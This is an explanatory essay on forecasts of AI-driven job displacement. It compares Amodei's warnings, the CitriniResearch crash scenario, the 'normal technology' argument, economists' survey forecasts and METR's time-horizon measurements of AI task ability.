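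This keeps everyone employed only if customers buy ten times as much. If they buy five times as much, the employer needs half as many workers, and if they buy twice as much, it needs a fifth as many. Amodei himself cautioned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption". Customers need time to find uses for cheaper services, and workers need time to retrain.

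In June he repeated the warning. *Anthropic's Amodei Advocates for AI-Related Job Displacement Plan* (2026) reports that he saw a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite efforts to reduce the harm, and thought this might be inherent in a technology that replicates human thinking so broadly. He proposed paying employers to keep staff and, if demand for labour fell permanently, a universal basic income. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026), he would fund the basic income by taxing AI companies or raising the tax on capital gains.

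In 2025, critics accused Amodei of exaggerating to promote his product. In May 2026, Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back*, linked the softer tone of both men to their companies' plans to sell shares to the public. Amodei's June essay does not fit this explanation well, because Anthropic was still planning its share sale when he resumed warning about lasting job losses.

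Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, is less alarmed. In July 2026 he wrote that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, and that he did not expect it to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. He did find weaker hiring of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*). If Amodei is right, the damage would begin there, but a mild and temporary adjustment would look the same. McCrory's forecast runs only to mid-2027, so both men could be right.

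### The economists' statement and Clark's figure

On 13 July 2026, four researchers published the statement "We Must Act Now": Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia (then on leave at Anthropic) and Tom Cunningham of METR. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports more than 200 signatories on the first day, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later there were close to 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Paul Krugman, Tyler Cowen and Daron Acemoglu signed, as did the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders and Economists Call for AI Guardrails to Protect Workers* lists ten signatories from Anthropic and six from OpenAI.

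The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster. They see a chance of much higher living standards and a risk of "large-scale job displacement", but don't estimate how many jobs would be lost or how likely this is. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of powerful AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it towards complementing people.

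John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. Acemoglu replied that steering is necessary because companies are now trying to build AI that displaces people from meaningful work. Korinek argues for moving quickly because societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

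The statement is good evidence that many leading economists take rapid displacement seriously, but not that they expect it. Cowen, for example, signed it a few months after publicly criticising the most detailed scenario of an AI jobs crisis.

In October, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who had also signed, told the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that in one of the company's internal models, American output reaches $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion now. In Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026), he concedes that this "sounds very outlandish" and says growth that large would require the technology to keep improving, as well as new industries and inventions.

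Output would have to grow by nearly 10% a year, about the rate in Amodei's imagined future, to rise from $30 trillion to $44 trillion in four years. The condition is also stricter than Clark's phrase suggests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026), the figure comes from the most extreme of three cases, in which AI improves rapidly and firms also adopt it rapidly. In the modest case, GDP reaches $34.1 trillion, which is growth of around 3% a year.

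Clark's figure is not a forecast of job losses. According to the Chinese news agency 财联社 (2026), he acknowledged that AI was already eliminating jobs in call centres and customer service, but said it was adding jobs in scientific research. He called the number of jobs in entirely new industries a major unknown.

### The Citrini scenario

The most detailed account of how cheap agents could wreck an economy is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the investment analysis firm CitriniResearch with the investor Alap Shah. It is written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of American shares is 38% below its October 2026 peak. The analysts call it "a scenario, not a prediction".

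The displacement begins in software, where coding agents become good enough for companies to build programs they used to rent. Software firms have to cut their prices, so they cut staff and spend part of the savings on AI. Firms that charge per user also lose revenue when their customers cut staff, because a customer with 15% fewer employees needs 15% fewer licences. The same process then spreads to insurance, travel booking, financial advice and other businesses that earn money by handling tasks their customers find tedious.

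In an ordinary recession companies cut investment, which would slow the spread of AI. CitriniResearch argues that this does not happen here, using the example of a company that spends $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI. The company cuts its spending on employees to $70 million and raises its spending on AI to $20 million. Its AI budget quadruples, but its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million, so weak sales give it more reason to buy AI.

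The people who lose their jobs are also the economy's biggest spenders. CitriniResearch says the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, and estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. In its scenario, an agent costing $200 a month replaces a product manager earning $180,000 a year, who then makes $45,000 as an Uber driver. Thousands of others also start driving, which pushes down drivers' pay. Eventually people with excellent credit records struggle to pay their mortgages. The central bank can cut interest rates, but that does not make their skills scarce again.

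*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the main reply, by Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities. Flight argues that companies will not adopt AI at an accelerating rate just because it can improve itself. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Replacing office workers would also take vastly more computing power than is used now. The extra demand would raise the price of computing power, and firms would stop replacing people once an agent cost more than a worker.

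Flight's other objection is that total demand need not collapse. When firms can produce more at lower cost, prices fall and profits rise, so customers can afford more and owners have more to invest or spend. Demand would collapse only if wages collapsed and the owners of capital spent almost none of their gains. He also noted that advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year.

The point about spending is the stronger of the two. Money that a company pays for AI becomes income for other people, including those who build data centres, and CitriniResearch doesn't fully explain why so little of it gets spent. The point about computing costs depends on how the agent's price compares with the manager's. The product manager costs $15,000 a month and the agent $200, so the agent's price would have to rise 75-fold before the manager was cheaper. But the $200 price is invented, and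 an agent that did the whole job might cost far more.

Even if Flight is right about demand, workers could still do badly. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period around 1800 when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Office workers' pay could likewise stagnate while output and profits rise.

The scenario's early dates already look too soon. In the scenario, there are about 1.7 unemployed people for every job opening by October 2026, but McCrory found roughly one per opening in July.

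### The argument in steps

These forecasts and scenarios draw on an argument with five steps. Each step needs an assumption that evidence could support or undermine.

1. Agents become able to do whole jobs. This assumes that they will soon need so little supervision that nobody has to stay in the job to direct them and catch their mistakes. McCrory found no occupation in the O\*NET database for which Anthropic's model Claude handles every task.

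2. Copies are cheap. Training a leading model is expensive but running another copy of it costs little, as Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* explains. The assumption is that an agent's full cost, including checking its work and repairing its errors, stays well below a salary even when many employers want computing power at once.

3. Competition forces firms to adopt agents. This assumes that firms can reorganise their work within a few years, and that they mostly use agents to employ fewer people. Amodei himself says that they could keep their staff and produce more.

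4. Workers who lose their jobs cannot move to other office work, because agents do that too. This assumes that agents learn new kinds of office work faster than people can retrain, and that new industries do not need many people. Manual and personal services may still hire, but at lower pay.

5. Spending falls, and further job losses follow. This assumes that the owners of AI companies and other businesses do not spend or invest enough to replace the lost wages, and that governments do not make up the difference.

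The first three steps are enough for large job cuts in particular occupations. Long-lasting unemployment across office work also requires the fourth. Only the crash CitriniResearch describes requires the fifth. Amodei imagines mass unemployment in a booming economy, whereas CitriniResearch imagines output shrinking by early 2027. Flight's argument about spending therefore weakens CitriniResearch's forecast much more than Amodei's.

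### What automated research would change

If AI automates its own improvement, agents could become able to do whole jobs sooner, but the larger effect would be on the fourth step. Suppose an office worker needs two years to retrain. If agents take over the new occupation five years after the worker left the old one, the worker gets three years of employment from retraining. If they take it over after one year, the worker is still in training and gets none. McCrory, who expects no large effect soon, accepts that standard economic models allow for much more extreme effects if AI begins to automate innovation itself.

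Some of the case holds even if AI research is not automated. Kokotajlo and colleagues based their chapters for 2025 and 2026 mostly on existing trends, and expected AI's effect on its own development to become large only in 2027. In their scenario, junior programmers are therefore in trouble before research is automated. Firms can take years to make full use of a technology, so agents no better than today's could go on replacing people in call centres and similar work. But if agents improved only slowly, workers would have longer to move into jobs that agents could not do, and unemployment of 10% to 20% by 2030 would be much less likely.

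Automated research could delay job losses for a while, because employers cannot replace workers with an agent that its maker will not sell. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain withholds its new model, Agent-2, from the public in January 2027, partly because of its dangers but mainly to use it for research.

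## The case for gradual change

Other forecasters accept that AI is improving quickly but expect work to change slowly. They argue that most of the delay comes after an AI system becomes capable, while companies turn it into products and employers work out how to use them. They draw on the history of earlier technologies and on surveys in which economists estimate future growth and employment.

### From invention to use

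*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the best-known version of the argument. It counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. The paper rejects the idea that AI is something like a separate species that will soon act for itself. It uses the phrase "normal technology" to describe today's AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it.

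Those who expect gradual change divide the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in the online law journal Jotwell illustrates this with legal work. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on top of it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool throughout their practice is diffusion. On this view, most advances in generative AI so far are inventions, a few are innovations, and widespread diffusion is still a distant goal. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, adds that testing a model does not show whether the products built on it are useful.

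Their central comparison is with electrification. At first, factory owners often replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, kept the old shafts and belts, and gained little. The big gains came some forty years later, after factories had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. An insurer that gives every claims handler an AI agent today is at a similar stage to the factory with one large motor. To employ far fewer handlers, it would have to change how claims arrive, who checks them and who is responsible for wrong decisions.

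Early evidence from firms fits this account. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms were using AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Most of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. They expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. A cut of that size across the American economy would eliminate roughly a million jobs. It would have to be more than eight times as large to push unemployment to 10%, the lower of Dario Amodei's two figures.

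In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They added "normal" to signal an alternative to the view that AI is unlike anything before it, but some readers thought the word meant that adapting would be easy. They want governments to build resilience, the capacity to adapt to harms that nobody can predict in detail. They concede that they should have made it clearer that resilience applies to diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

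The argument does not rule out automated AI research in 2027. An AI company makes its own agents, already knows how to use them, and needs no customer's permission to let them run experiments, so it can avoid many of the delays a hospital or bank would face. Kokotajlo could be right about research at the leading company while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about jobs nearly everywhere else.

The main weakness of the historical comparison is that electric motors could not redesign factories. An agent that can do a remote worker's job can use the worker's email and software, and write the programs that connect it to the firm's records. If agents do much of the work needed to adopt them, the decades of delay after earlier inventions are a poor guide to how fast they will spread. A new firm can also build itself around agents from the start and take customers from firms that are slow to reorganise.

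However, some obstacles do not depend on the technology. A better agent does not change who is liable for a mistaken diagnosis or end a five-year contract early. New firms also need time to win customers, particularly in regulated industries. The objection is therefore strongest for work that firms already outsource online, such as customer service or routine programming, and weakest where the law requires a qualified person to sign off. Another reply, *ai is not normal technology*, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is true, it is not evidence against the essay's argument.

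### A rising tide

Slow diffusion would be less reassuring if AI went from useless to excellent at an occupation's tasks within a few months, because employers and workers would get no warning. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI improves this way. In the paper's terms, a crashing wave is a jump from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding, and a rising tide is steady improvement at almost all tasks at once.

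The researchers, at MIT FutureTech, started from the tasks in the O\*NET database and kept those on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. They wrote 12,078 realistic examples covering 6,648 tasks and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work then scored the answers from 1 to 9, producing more than 60,000 evaluations. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 meant that it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant that it was better.

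The models scored at least 7 on 60% of the attempts, at least 8 on about 50%, and 9 on 27%. Success varied less between kinds of work than one might expect, from 50% in legal work to 69% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. It was 64% in office and administrative support and 56% in computing and mathematics.

To distinguish a wave from a tide, the researchers measured how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. They fitted this curve, in which *T* is the time a person needs:

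log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(*T*)

β is the change in an AI's log-odds of success when a task becomes ten times as long. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure. Mertens and colleagues found a β of −0.27. When they applied the same method to METR's data, which come largely from software and research tasks, they got −1.08. The table shows what each value would mean for an AI that completes half of all one-hour tasks.

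| Length of task | Success if β is −0.27 | Success if β is −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 57% | 75% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 43% | 25% |
| 100 hours | 37% | 10% |

Suppose the AI's time horizon grows tenfold, so that it completes half of all ten-hour tasks. Its success rate on one-hour tasks then rises from 50% to 75% on the steep curve, but only to 57% on the flat one. The time horizon can therefore grow rapidly while success at any particular task improves only modestly.

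In the MIT data, the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than most of the trends behind the 2027 forecasts. But success on tasks of a fixed length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models went from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate took between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve.

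Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, the best models will produce acceptable answers on 88% to 97% of attempts by 2030, depending on the length of the task. They project that the models will produce answers better than an average worker's on 78% to 91% of attempts. Near-perfect success at average quality might come around 2035. The researchers consider these dates early because they assume that computing power and algorithms will keep improving at recent rates.

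That assumption looked less generous by November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI at about twice its historical rate. If progress on office tasks doubled in speed from January 2027, the level projected for the start of 2030 would arrive in mid-2028. Workers would still have warning, but half as much time to prepare.

The study may also make long tasks look easier than they are. The models received all the information they needed in a single prompt and had to reply in no more than 700 words. They did not have to open files, find missing facts or deal with colleagues over several days. A week's work that fits into one prompt may have lost much of what made it take a week, which would flatten the curve. The researchers found that errors in the reported task lengths could explain the gap with METR's data only if the typical error were more than fivefold. They think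 it more likely that the pattern is different for open-ended office tasks than for finding a bug or implementing a known algorithm.

High success rates on individual tasks also leave work for people. If an AI does an employee's ten daily tasks and gets each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it finishes only about 60% of days without a mistake. Somebody has to find the errors, at least where they matter. Mertens and colleagues expect many jobs to change so that AI does some tasks and people do the rest. They note that wages could rise or fall depending on which tasks AI takes.

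A tide is still bad for workers in one way. If AI improves at all text-based work together, someone who loses one office job cannot easily move to another that AI does badly. This supports the step in the displacement argument that lasting unemployment depends on. The researchers think governments have several years to prepare, but they expect little office work to be unaffected.

### What economists expect

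*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts of the American economy collected from five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour, but only 147 of the 4,866 invited finished it, and only two of the economists in the final sample came from the pool of well-known names. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting their answers to correct for this changed the results little.

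Each person gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030.

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

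An ability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as a person does today. Respondents knew that the scenarios described what AI could do and that actual use might lag. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The superforecasters gave the rapid scenario about 13%, and the public gave it 18%.

Respondents then gave an overall forecast for the economy, based on everything they believed, and a separate forecast assuming each of the three scenarios. The table shows the economists' median overall forecasts and their median forecasts assuming rapid progress.

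| Measure | Recent level | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | about 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

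The overall forecasts are close to past trends, but they include some effect from AI. The economists' growth forecast for 2030 is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts the researchers compared it with. Their participation forecast for 2050 is almost four percentage points below the Congressional Budget Office's forecast of about 62%.

The rapid column for unemployment looks surprisingly mild, given that AI can by then do all clerical work, partly because participation falls and people who leave the labour force aren't counted as unemployed. Combining the median forecasts for unemployment and participation suggests that about 52% of adults would have jobs in 2050 in the rapid scenario, down from about 60% in 2025. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million lost jobs to AI in that scenario, by comparing it with the slow one, in which participation is 59.2%. The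 rest of the decline comes mostly from an ageing population and other trends unrelated to AI.

Even with rapid AI progress, the economists expect white-collar jobs to keep roughly their present share of the labour force, about a fifth, in both 2030 and 2050. They expect a steeper fall in skilled trades and industrial work, from about 13% now to 8% in 2050. In the same scenario, AI experts and superforecasters expect lower white-collar shares, of 18% and 16% respectively. AI experts also expect 8% unemployment and 5.3% annual growth by 2050. No group's median forecast reaches the 10% to 20% unemployment that Amodei warned of.

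The economists' most common reason for expecting such modest growth was slow and uneven diffusion, and many cited electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned trade wars, falling immigration, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, the most optimistic fifth of respondents tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

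The economists were also much less certain than their medians alone would suggest. Their typical range for labor force participation in 2050 after rapid progress was 45.5% to 61%, and was meant to contain the true figure four times out of five. At the bottom of that range, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce. In a separate panel run by the Kent Clark Center at Chicago Booth, Iván Werning of MIT was similarly uncertain, saying that earlier automation did not bring high overall unemployment but that this technology may be different.

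In the same survey, 72% of economists supported retraining for displaced workers, but only 14% supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. Several economists doubted that retraining could keep up if progress were rapid.

### Where the experts disagree

Job forecasts can differ because forecasters expect different advances in AI or because they expect the same advances to have different effects. Tom Cunningham, now at METR, argued in 2025 that forecasters disagreed mainly about the advances. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread.

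The researchers turned each economist's range of answers into a probability distribution and pooled the results. They then used a standard identity:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between scenarios

The first term measures how much outcomes vary when the AI scenario is fixed, and the second measures how much the expected outcome changes from one scenario to another. The researchers split each term again into each economist's own uncertainty and the disagreement among economists. The shares for labour force participation were as follows.

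| Source of the spread | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' own uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Economists' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread in economists' forecasts of labor force participation reflects uncertainty rather than disagreement. Where economists disagree, they differ far more about how highly capable AI would affect participation than about how likely it is to arrive by 2030. The same is true of their forecasts for growth, unemployment and wealth.

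The method is limited because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios into one, and because each scenario combines abilities that may not arrive together, such as legal research and washing dishes. Two economists who imagine different machines when they read "rapid" will appear to disagree about economics even if they don't. Karger and colleagues think this matters little, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly expected the same thing, which was faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robots.

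Arithmetic also helps explain why the last row is so small. Disagreement about when AI will arrive affects a jobs forecast only to the extent that AI's arrival affects jobs, and most of these economists expect a small effect. The next table shows this for 2030, treating the medians as averages. The economists' figures imply participation of about 61.3% without rapid progress. The 60% chance of rapid progress and the fall to 50% are invented.

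| Chance of rapid progress | Participation if it happens | Expected participation in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| 60% | 59.3% | 60.1% |
| 14% | 50% | 59.7% |
| 60% | 50% | 54.5% |

Adopting much earlier dates for AI while keeping the economists' view of its effects changes the forecast by less than one point. Adopting both the earlier dates and the larger effect changes it by six and a half points. A jobs forecast therefore needs more than a date for automated AI research. It also needs a view on how fast firms would adopt the resulting systems and whether displaced workers would find other work. The survey's rapid scenario also differs from a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could exist without cheap household robots.

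Anthropic's own survey suggests otherwise. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) asked American adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions. Among the adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong, which suggests that the groups disagree more about AI than about economics.

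According to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey took place in August 2026 and covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 members of staff. On average, employed adults thought AI could do 28% of their working hours by 2030, and staff thought it could do 75%. When the researchers put the answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median adult's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. Different beliefs about how much time AI saves explained the largest share of this gap. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts a task to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of the staff.

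The two surveys can both be right, because they compare different people. Most economists in the first survey gave rapid progress a fairly low probability, so they disagreed little about AI. Anthropic's employees disagree a great deal with everyone else. They also have a financial interest in AI's success, and their own work, much of it programming, is unusually easy to speed up with current models. Even if they are right about their own jobs, they may be wrong to expect similar savings elsewhere.

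The growth figures also depend heavily on how researchers obtained them. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly, the median forecast was about 2.4% a year up to 2030. Anthropic's model, using the public's beliefs about tasks, produced a figure more than twice as high. The samples and dates differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Either people fail to think through what their beliefs about AI imply, or the model leaves out obstacles that people have in mind.

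### How well the surveys have aged

Earlier surveys of AI researchers show why such medians should not be treated as settled. The largest, by Katja Grace and colleagues, included 2,778 researchers in 2023. The median date these researchers gave for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. These dates are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how quickly expert opinion can change, apart from any effect of question wording.

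Karger and colleagues finished collecting forecasts in February 2026, so their respondents had not seen METR's November estimate or the other results that led the AI Futures Project to move its dates. Opinion had begun to shift while the survey was still open. In February, members of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions experts repeatedly, gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the main survey's respondents had, though the two groups' forecasts for the economy were almost the same.

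Economists surveyed later in the year still expected growth. According to 三立新聞網's *金融時報調查* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the *Financial Times* reported in October that economists expected AI to raise growth over the next ten years in the major economies other than the United States and China, without causing mass unemployment. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) summarises results, dated 30 November, from the newspaper's survey of macroeconomists with the Booth School at the University of Chicago. The economists expected continued growth, and their most common forecast for the start of the next recession was 2029 or later. They thought the most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending.

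These economists are more concerned that investors will stop paying for AI, which is almost the opposite of the CitriniResearch scenario, where AI works so well that consumers lose their incomes. But a forecast of continued growth does not exclude severe job losses, since Amodei warned of high unemployment in a booming economy.

A more serious worry is that economists are extending past trends. The survey by Karger and colleagues displayed historical data prominently beside the questions, and the researchers accept that this may have kept the answers too close to past values. Every group's median forecast for growth up to 2030 was between 2.4% and 2.5%, although the groups disagreed about the chances of rapid progress. The February panel's answers also fit this explanation, because its members became more confident about AI but barely changed their economic forecasts.

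The economists can defend giving past trends this much weight. American growth stayed within a narrow range through the arrival of computers and the internet, when people also predicted upheaval. They also moved away from the trend when told to assume rapid progress, forecasting labor force participation of 59.3%, which would be lower than in any full year since the 1960s. Still, no earlier technology could do most office work by itself, so the historical record is a weak guide to the rapid scenario. The economists are also least certain about that scenario.

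Forecasters have underestimated AI before and may be doing so again. Even the AI Futures Project's model had given a very low probability to the speed-up that METR's November estimate implied. This is a good reason to raise the 14% probability that economists gave to rapid progress, but a weaker reason to change their view of how it would affect the economy, because forecasts of sudden economic damage, such as CitriniResearch's, have so far tended to be too early.

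The economists' view of how quickly AI will be adopted is easier to check than their forecasts for 2050. They estimated that generative AI assisted about 3% of American working hours in 2024 and would assist 10% in 2030, or 24% if progress were rapid. If the share passes 20% well before 2030, firms will have adopted AI much faster than the economists expected, and slow adoption was their main reason for expecting so little change.

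## Do results on tests carry over to real work?

Forecasts that AI research will be automated in 2027 rely heavily on test results, and many people who expect gradual change doubt that such results show much about how well AI can do real work. The most influential results are METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks. Whether longer horizons mean that an Automated Coder is closer, or that an office worker's job is at risk, depends on how similar METR's tasks are to the work companies need done.

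### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It uses 170 tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours. One of these, which takes 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another after working out the rules from examples. The last seven are research problems in machine learning that take eight hours each.

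People with the relevant skills then attempted the tasks while METR timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. If too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts.

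METR gives AI agents the same tasks, usually several times each, and records whether they succeed. It ignores how long they take. Finally, it fits a curve relating each agent's success to the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve like this:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to office tasks. Here *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the length of the task. More capable agents have a higher α, and a larger β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the length at which β × log₂(*t*) equals α. When *p* is 80%, the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter.

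The slope β determines how much shorter a model's horizon is at higher success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.6. By November 2026 the best public models had reached a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The table applies the same slope to one of them.

| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
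| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The last row is the least certain, because the curve is unreliable far from its middle. But an employer who can tolerate only rare failures still has to give the agent tasks much shorter than the headline figure, or pay someone to check its work.

A 50% horizon is an average across tasks. An agent tends to be reliable at some tasks of a given length and to fail consistently at others. Nguyen and Fithian studied repeated attempts by an agent at the same task and found that all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. This consistency helps an employer who can learn which tasks to hand over, but it also means that running a failed task again is often a waste of money.

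### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. The best, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of around 50 minutes, and the longest horizon doubled about every seven months.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Progress then looked faster. Among models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 131 days, compared with every 165 days on the old tasks. Part of the change came from new estimates for models METR had already measured. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. Over the whole period since 2019, the time horizon doubled more slowly, every 196 days.

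*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in the 20 November update. The researchers had added harder tasks with checkable answers, and public models reached up to 27 hours on these tasks.

| Published | Models or tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
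| January 2026 | Models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Harder tasks added | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

These figures do not show a steady acceleration. The doubling time METR published in November was longer than the one it had found in January for models released since 2024. The result depends on which models and tasks go into the calculation.

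Forecasters often ask when the horizon will reach a month of work, or 167 hours. Starting from 27 hours, it has to grow about 6.2-fold:

log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings

2.6 × 3.6 months ≈ 9 months

2.6 × 7 months ≈ 18 months

That gives a date around September 2027 at the new rate and May 2028 at the old one. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected this between late 2028 and early 2031. If the 80% horizon remains five times shorter, it will need another 2.3 doublings to reach the same length, or about eight months at the new rate.

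The calculation assumes that horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, which requires companies to keep finding the computing power and better methods that sustained it. It also assumes that nobody deliberately slows the work down, and it applies only to tasks like METR's. Some forecasters require a horizon longer than a month. In April, Kokotajlo required a one-year horizon at 80% reliability for an Automated Coder, which is about two and a half years away at a constant 3.6 months per doubling. Forecasts of automated research in 2027 therefore need something more than this trend, such as a further acceleration or the direct evidence that AI is speeding up research.

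### Tidy tasks and messy jobs

Unlike METR's tasks, office work rarely comes with complete instructions and a program that scores the result. METR's tasks also require much less background knowledge than the average task in the middle of a large project. Yet Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people often share screenshots of METR's graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers.

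Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or conditions changed while the agent worked. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But models improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messy ones.

METR also tested agents on jobs from its own software projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's regular maintainers. The agents' results were consistent with their measured horizons only when the length of a job was based on the contractors' times. A horizon of 27 hours for a newcomer could therefore correspond to between 1.5 and 5.4 hours for an employee who knows the code. The employee's figure is the relevant one for a firm deciding whether to replace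 that employee.

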